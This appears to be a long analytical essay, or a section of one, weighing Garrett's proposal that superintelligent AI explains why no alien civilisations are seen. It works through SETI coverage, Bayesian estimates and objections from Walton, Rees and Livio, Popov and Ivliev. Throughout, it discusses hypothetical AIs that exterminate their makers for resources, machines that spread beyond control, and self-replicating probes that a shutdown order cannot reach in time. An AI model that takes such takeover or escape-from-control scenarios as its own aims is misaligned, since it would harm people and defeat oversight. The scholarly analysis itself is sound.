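Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, defined a search space with eight dimensions, including position, frequency, bandwidth and how often a signal repeats, and added up the share that the major radio surveys had examined. The total was about 6 × 10<sup>-18</sup>, which is like looking for fish in the oceans by examining 8,000 litres of seawater, enough to fill a large hot tub. Surveys since 2018 have increased the share, but it is still tiny.

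The fraction that astronomers have searched depends on how long transmitters last. Margot, Croft and colleagues (2019) explain in *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* that an earlier estimate by the astronomer Jill Tarter and colleagues corresponds to 2,100 litres of ocean if transmitters last three billion years. If they last 100 years, the figure is 0.07 millilitres, little more than a drop, so astronomers have searched least for civilisations as short-lived as Garrett's.

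Searches for waste heat cover far more possible civilisations, since any civilisation that uses energy must give off heat, whether or not it wants to communicate. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, examined about 100,000 galaxies. None could contain a civilisation that turns more than 85% of the starlight into heat, and only 50 were bright enough in the infrared to allow more than 50%. Dust and star formation can produce the same glow, so those 50 aren't promising candidates. The limit is loose, because a civilisation could fill its galaxy and use a tenth of the starlight without exceeding it.

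### Why field of view cuts both ways

Garrett argues that the radio searches would fail because large telescopes look at a tiny patch of sky and would almost certainly miss one or two civilisations somewhere in the Galaxy. He wants instruments that can watch the whole sky at once and complains that astronomers often neglect field of view in favour of sensitivity and bandwidth.

Garrett is right that Price and colleagues searched only a small patch of sky, 22.1 square degrees or about 0.05% of the whole. His formula gives two civilisations for an *L* of 200 years and a hundred for an *L* of 10,000. Even if the search would have detected any civilisation in that patch, at any distance, it would have found nothing 99.9% of the time with two civilisations placed at random on the sky, and about 95% of the time with a hundred. The null result therefore hardly distinguishes an *L* of 200 years from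 one of 10,000.

Distance also makes detection harder. By Prantzos's formula, a hundred civilisations would typically be about 8,000 light-years apart, but Margot could detect a transmitter like Arecibo's only within 415 light-years. A transmitter 8,000 light-years away would have to be about 370 times as powerful to be detected.

All-sky searches have begun, but they give up sensitivity. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) describes a search of the entire visible hemisphere in a single 30-second observation, which produced three candidates, all rejected after closer inspection. The search was roughly a hundred times less sensitive to a narrow signal than Margot's. Even the long-running project described in *SETI@home* (2025) reached its best sensitivity over only about 2% of the sky.

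### Consistent with the data or supported by them

Garrett mostly claims only that short lifetimes are consistent with the null results, which is true. He goes further when he writes that the absence of galaxy-spanning civilisations reinforces the notion of a filter that stops them within a few centuries. Data are consistent with a hypothesis if they could easily have occurred while it was true, but they support it over a rival only if they are more probable under the hypothesis than under the rival.

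The radio searches barely pass this test. If you began by thinking an *L* of 200 years and an *L* of 10,000 equally likely, the rough figures of 99.9% and 95% would move you from 50:50 to about 51:49. The stronger evidence, the absence of any visible expansion through space, has to be compared with more than one rival. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

| Hypothesis | Probability before looking | Chance of seeing no expansion if true | Probability after looking |
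|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are common and long-lived | 33% | 1% | 1% |
| Civilisations are common, but AI destroys them | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Civilisations almost never arise | 33% | 99% | 66% |

The 50% allows for the possibility that an AI that destroys its makers then settles the Galaxy. With these numbers, the silence nearly eliminates the hypothesis that civilisations are common and long-lived, but leaves the probability of the AI hypothesis unchanged. If you think such machines would almost always stay at home and raise the 50% to 90%, the AI hypothesis rises to 47%, but the hypothesis that civilisations are rare is still more probable, at 52%. Finding independently evolved bacteria on Mars, Bostrom's example, would do more to change that order than another radio survey that detects nothing, though it would favour every late filter and not AI in particular.

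## Objections and new explanations from 2024 to 2026

Garrett brought his paper to a wide audience with an article in The Conversation in May 2024. He also gave comments to Leonard David's website Inside Outer Space. Paul Gilster's post on Centauri Dreams in October 2024 drew 54 comments, several of them sceptical. By June 2026, Universe Today had covered a newer paper by Sergey Ivliev that responds in part to Garrett's proposal.

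### Where are the machines?

An ASI that kills its makers still exists afterwards, so if AI has ended millions of civilisations in this way, the Galaxy ought to contain many such machines, and some of them should have spread. On Centauri Dreams, Gilster wrote that a limit of 100 to 200 years may apply to living beings but needn't apply to the machines that replace them, whose activities should show up in searches for technosignatures. One of his readers found it illogical that Garrett's ASI would help with space exploration but apparently never explore space on its own.

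The reasoning is older than Garrett's paper. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) recounts that Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that self-reproducing probes could explore the Galaxy, and concluded that intelligent aliens don't exist. Tipler's probes needed a civilisation that wanted to send them, but an ASI could send itself even after removing its makers.

Garrett's own formula shows how large the problem is, though he doesn't do this sum. If *N* is 0.01 times *L*, the Galaxy gains one new civilisation a century. At a constant rate, that makes 50 million in the past five billion years. Nearly all of them arose early enough for their machines to have crossed the Galaxy by now, since the crossing takes about ten million years even at a hundredth of the speed of light. If *p* is the chance that a civilisation leaves behind machines that spread, the expected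 number of such machine successors is

$$50{,}000{,}000 \times p$$

The expected number is below one only if *p* is below 1 in 50 million. At exactly that value, the chance that the Galaxy has none is only about 37%. For that chance to reach 95%, *p* would have to be about 1 in a billion.

War would reduce the number of ASIs, but not by enough to explain why we see none. Even if 99 civilisations in 100 destroyed themselves and all their computers in wars, and only one in 100 fell to an ASI, there would still be 500,000 ASIs, and every one would have to stay at home or die.

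The calculation depends on Garrett's optimistic value for biology. If the product of the biological and social factors were one in a million instead of one in ten, the Galaxy would have produced only about 500 civilisations in five billion years, and *p* would only have to be below 1 in 500. But if civilisations were that rare, there would be much less need for AI to explain why we have not detected any.

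Other galaxies could make the problem worse. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a paper in which the astronomer David Kipping asks whether self-replicating machines should also have spread between galaxies, since a machine could survive the journey. If machines from a thousand galaxies like ours could have reached us by now, *p* would have to be a thousand times smaller still.

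*Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, by Craig Walton, an earth scientist at ETH Zurich and Cambridge, sets out what an AI filter would require. The AI must survive long enough to eliminate its makers, then come to an end before it colonises anything, and this must happen every time. Walton finds that contrived. He thinks it more reasonable that the same event kills both the makers and the machines, or that humanity is the first species in the Galaxy to get this far. If we are first, AI could still be extremely dangerous, but the lack of alien signals would not be evidence about our chances of survival.

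A reader objected to Walton that settling space might be too hard even for machines, because the smallest mistake there is fatal. Walton replied that machines are already leaving the Solar System, and that he would no longer fear an AI that couldn't colonise space. His reply is a good one for settling the Moon and the asteroids. Reaching another star and building a factory there is much harder, but an ASI would have billions of years to try.

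Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra agree with Garrett that ASI might threaten humanity within a few centuries, but they find the consequences for the Fermi paradox "less clear-cut". Many researchers expect any aliens we find to be machines, because some habitable planets are billions of years older than Earth and machines are better suited to long voyages. Whether an ASI would also endanger itself, or ASIs from other planets, is more speculative.

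They also consider what it would mean to find an alien ASI. If building one requires only a small step beyond our present technology, the discovery would be reassuring, because it would suggest that the filter is behind us or far ahead. If it requires a major advance, finding machines with no sign of life around them would be evidence for a late filter of Garrett's kind. Bailey had this kind of evidence in mind, but finding it would also end the silence that Garrett wanted to explain.

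### Ways to account for the missing machines

Garrett answered, in comments to Inside Outer Space, that AI could end all intelligence on Earth, including its post-biological forms, before anyone had moved off the planet. He said that if biological and post-biological civilisations both last only a few hundred years, they come and go without overlapping in time.

This fits a nuclear war, which would destroy the AI too, but it doesn't fit well with an ASI releasing an engineered virus, because the ASI would inherit an undamaged planet with no competitors. It might die if it struck before it could maintain its own hardware, but Garrett finds it hard to imagine an ASI that needs a biological civilisation. A reader of Walton's post suggested that an AI could be clever enough to destroy its makers but so prone to error in unfamiliar situations that it later destroys itself. Some AIs might do so,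 but to explain the silence practically all of them would have to, including those that had just planned and carried out the extermination of a species.

Martin Rees and Mario Livio proposed in *Scientific American* in 2024 that the machines survive but have no urge to spread. In the passage that Walton quotes, they reason that natural selection favors aggression and expansion to some degree, and that machines won't evolve by natural selection. Walton disagrees, arguing that evolution needs only variation, inheritance and some non-random selection, all of which software can have. An AI spread over many light-years couldn't keep its copies identical, because signals travel no faster than light and each copy would have to adapt to local materials and energy. The copies that reproduced most would then become the most common.

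Walton's argument applies only once the machines have started to spread. It doesn't show that the first one would leave home, so Rees and Livio could be right about many AIs. Their proposal is much harder to combine with Garrett's. Garrett's ASI has a motive to kill people because they take up energy and space, and an ASI that cares about energy has an obvious reason to want more of the Sun's. For both proposals to hold, it would have to kill a planet's inhabitants for their resources and then seek nothing beyond that planet for billions of years.

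A similar proposal is the "dark planet", a world run by an ASI but with no technology visible to an outside observer. The ASI might stop once it had achieved a limited goal. It might prefer simulated worlds to real ones, or hide from possible attackers. It might also move somewhere cold, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature.

The argument from cold is weaker than it sounds. At a hundred times Earth's distance from the Sun, an object has about a tenth of the temperature it would have at Earth's distance, so each unit of energy could erase ten times as many bits. But sunlight there is 10,000 times weaker, so a square metre of solar collector would support only a thousandth as much computing as it would near Earth. Hiding is a better motive, but it makes sense only if something dangerous might be out there, and a hunter that roams the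 Galaxy is the sort of machine that nobody has seen. As with Rees and Livio's proposal, nearly every ASI would have to make the same choice and keep to it.

The "deadly probes" hypothesis doesn't require so many identical choices. As Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra describe it, stealthy self-replicating probes dominate the Galaxy and destroy new civilisations at an early stage. One population of probes could then account for the silence, as a single hostile AI does in Bailey's version. Our survival is hard to reconcile with this, because Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen, a possible sign of life, for about 2.4 billion years, and we have been leaking radio waves for about a century. The probes would have to leave living planets alone until technology developed there, and then be slow to attack. If the hypothesis were true, regulating our own AI wouldn't save us, because the danger would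 come from another civilisation's AI.

### Garrett's explanation without extinction

Garrett (2025) offered a different explanation in *Blink and you'll miss it*. He argued that civilisations may be common and long-lived, but that AI speeds up their technology so much that they soon stop using anything we can detect. Carl Sagan made a similar proposal in 1973, that a civilisation 1,000 years ahead of ours might be beyond our "communication horizon". Garrett replaces the fixed 1,000 years with a period that depends on how fast technology advances.

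He gives a civilisation a technological level *K* that grows exponentially from a starting level *K*<sub>0</sub>:

$$K(t) = K_0 e^{\alpha t}$$

Here *α* is the growth rate. We can detect the civilisation only while its level lies between *K*<sub>min</sub>, below which its signals are too weak, and *K*<sub>max</sub>, above which it uses technology that we don't know how to look for. Solving the equation for the times at which the civilisation reaches each level gives

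$$t_1 = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{K_{\text{min}}}{K_0}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{K_{\text{max}}}{K_0}$$

The detection window *τ* is the time between them:

$$\tau = t_2 - t_1 = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{K_{\text{max}}}{K_{\text{min}}}$$

Since *α* equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time, the window is just the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed to get from *K*<sub>min</sub> to *K*<sub>max</sub>. Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold before it becomes obsolete, which takes about 20 doublings. He then puts *τ* in place of *L* in the Drake equation and keeps the same optimistic factors as in 2024, so the number of detectable civilisations is about 0.01 × *τ*:

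| Doubling time | *α* per year | Detection window *τ* | Detectable civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.007 | about 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | 0.03 | about 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | 0.14 | about 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | about 20 years | 0.2 |

Far more civilisations can exist than we can detect. If each one lasts a million years, the same factors give 10,000 in the Galaxy today, but we could detect only one of them if their technology doubled every five years.

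The result hardly depends on the millionfold improvement. Raising it to a factor of 10<sup>15</sup> would make the windows only two and a half times as long. The result depends much more on the doubling times, which have a weak basis. The doubling times of 100 and 25 years come from Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how fast human knowledge doubled up to 1900 and by 1950. For the five-year doubling time, Garrett points to computer chips and AI models, which have improved faster than that, and allows for slower progress elsewhere. He also writes that growth is essentially linear when *α* is far below 1 and takes off when it exceeds 1. That can't be right, because growth at any constant positive *α* is exponential, and the value of *α* depends on whether you measure time in years or centuries.

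A bigger problem is that *K* measures how advanced a civilisation is, not how hard it is to detect. Garrett's best evidence for linking the two is Earth's own radio use, which shifted within 50 years from a few powerful antennas broadcasting in all directions to billions of weak mobile devices that use higher frequencies and spread their signals over wide bands. But he also cites simulations in which the combined leakage from mobile networks and radar would still be detectable to an advanced civilisation.

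Garrett lists several things that could keep a civilisation detectable for longer. It might be slow to replace expensive infrastructure, pause some technologies for safety, or leave automatic beacons running for millennia. An advanced AI might build better radio beacons instead of giving up radio. He also notes that growth rates would vary across the Galaxy and that we would be more likely to find civilisations that grow slowly.

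As with *L*, a few exceptions can raise the average greatly. If nine civilisations in ten were detectable for 100 years and the tenth left a beacon that ran for 10,000, the number detectable would rise from 1 to 11. Astronomers have covered so little of the radio search space that there is no strong reason to share Garrett's view that we might expect to have found such beacons already.

Very large structures are even harder to reconcile with a short detection window. Garrett recommends looking for waste heat from structures that collect a star's energy, which he thinks could last for millions of years. This is sensible advice, but a civilisation with such a structure would be detectable for that long. The more often civilisations build them, the less a short window can explain the lack of detections.

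Garrett's 2025 explanation therefore accounts for missing radio signals much better than for the absence of visible expansion. His own factors imply that 50 million civilisations have arisen in five billion years, and under this explanation most of them may have survived with extremely advanced machines. Yet none has visibly filled the Galaxy. Hart's objection is at least as strong here as it was against extinction, because a civilisation that stops using radio can still send ships.

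Garrett doesn't withdraw his earlier claim. He cites the 2024 paper when he says control of AI may prove elusive, and he ends by wondering whether human intelligence will still be around to witness future discoveries. But he contrasts the new explanation with "rarity or self-destruction", and he thinks it reasonable to assume that any existing aliens have already been through the transition to advanced AI. In 2024 he thought almost none got through it. Some civilisations could die out and others could survive but become undetectable, but the typical one can't do both within 200 years of inventing radio.

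### Would a rational AI stay at home?

In May 2026 the astrophysicist Sergey Popov, writing in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, proposed another explanation that doesn't involve extinction. As Ivliev summarises it, civilisations become so complex that they hand more and more of their major decisions to AI. If the main motives for spreading through the Galaxy are irrational ones such as prestige and romance, a rational AI will have little reason to do it. The civilisations may live on comfortably without building galactic empires that others could detect.

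Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, replied the following month. He accepts that an AI might reject flag-planting and heroic voyages, but he thinks it would have good reasons to send small, quiet probes. These could study other planets and carry copies of a civilisation's knowledge, or even its genomes, to places that a disaster at home couldn't reach. He thinks Popov needs to explain why a rational AI would refuse to make such backups.

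Sending these probes would take little energy. Ivliev's example is a 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light, which has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. The sunlight falling on a square kilometre at Earth's distance from the Sun delivers that much energy in about nine hours. About 10,000 stars lie within 100 light-years, so a civilisation launching one probe a year could send one to each star over 10,000 years. If each successful probe then built two or three more from local materials, there could be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

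He sums up the decision as a simple condition:

$$pV > c$$

Here *p* is the chance, per billion years, of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation with no backup. *V* is the value the civilisation places on its survival and heritage, and *c* is the share of its energy budget that the probes would use. He argues that almost any civilisation that cares about its future should send some probes, because *c* is tiny.

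The condition should multiply *p* by the chance that the probes would preserve what matters, because a backup is worth only as much as it reduces the loss. The cost should also include the danger of the probes themselves. Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that self-reproducing probes could infect the Galaxy, and that advanced civilisations might avoid building them for that reason. Ivliev answers that a careful AI would limit their reproduction and keep the power to shut them down. But a shutdown order would take a century to travel 100 light-years. By Walton's reasoning, the distant copies would be changing in the meantime, so a cautious AI might well decide that it is safest to build no probes.

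Ivliev's stronger objection is that Popov's explanation requires nearly every AI to decide this way. Rationality doesn't determine what an AI values, and a single AI that wanted backups could fill a large region in a few million years. Ivliev therefore concludes that no old civilisation within reach of us ever ran its own industry in space with AI. He places the filter before that stage, which comes one step after Garrett's ASI, and guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from reaching it.

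The argument for backups also applies to an ASI that has killed its makers. On a single planet, it would be exposed to every local disaster, so almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to put a copy of itself elsewhere. If Ivliev is right about the cost, surviving machines are an even harder problem for Garrett's argument.

But if the expansion is as quiet as Ivliev expects, we can't be confident that it hasn't happened. He treats the lack of alien artefacts near Earth as evidence that no old civilisation sent any, but admits that searches for them are underdeveloped. He recommends looking on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits around the Solar System. Until someone searches these places thoroughly, a dead 10-kilogram probe could lie undetected on any of millions of asteroids.
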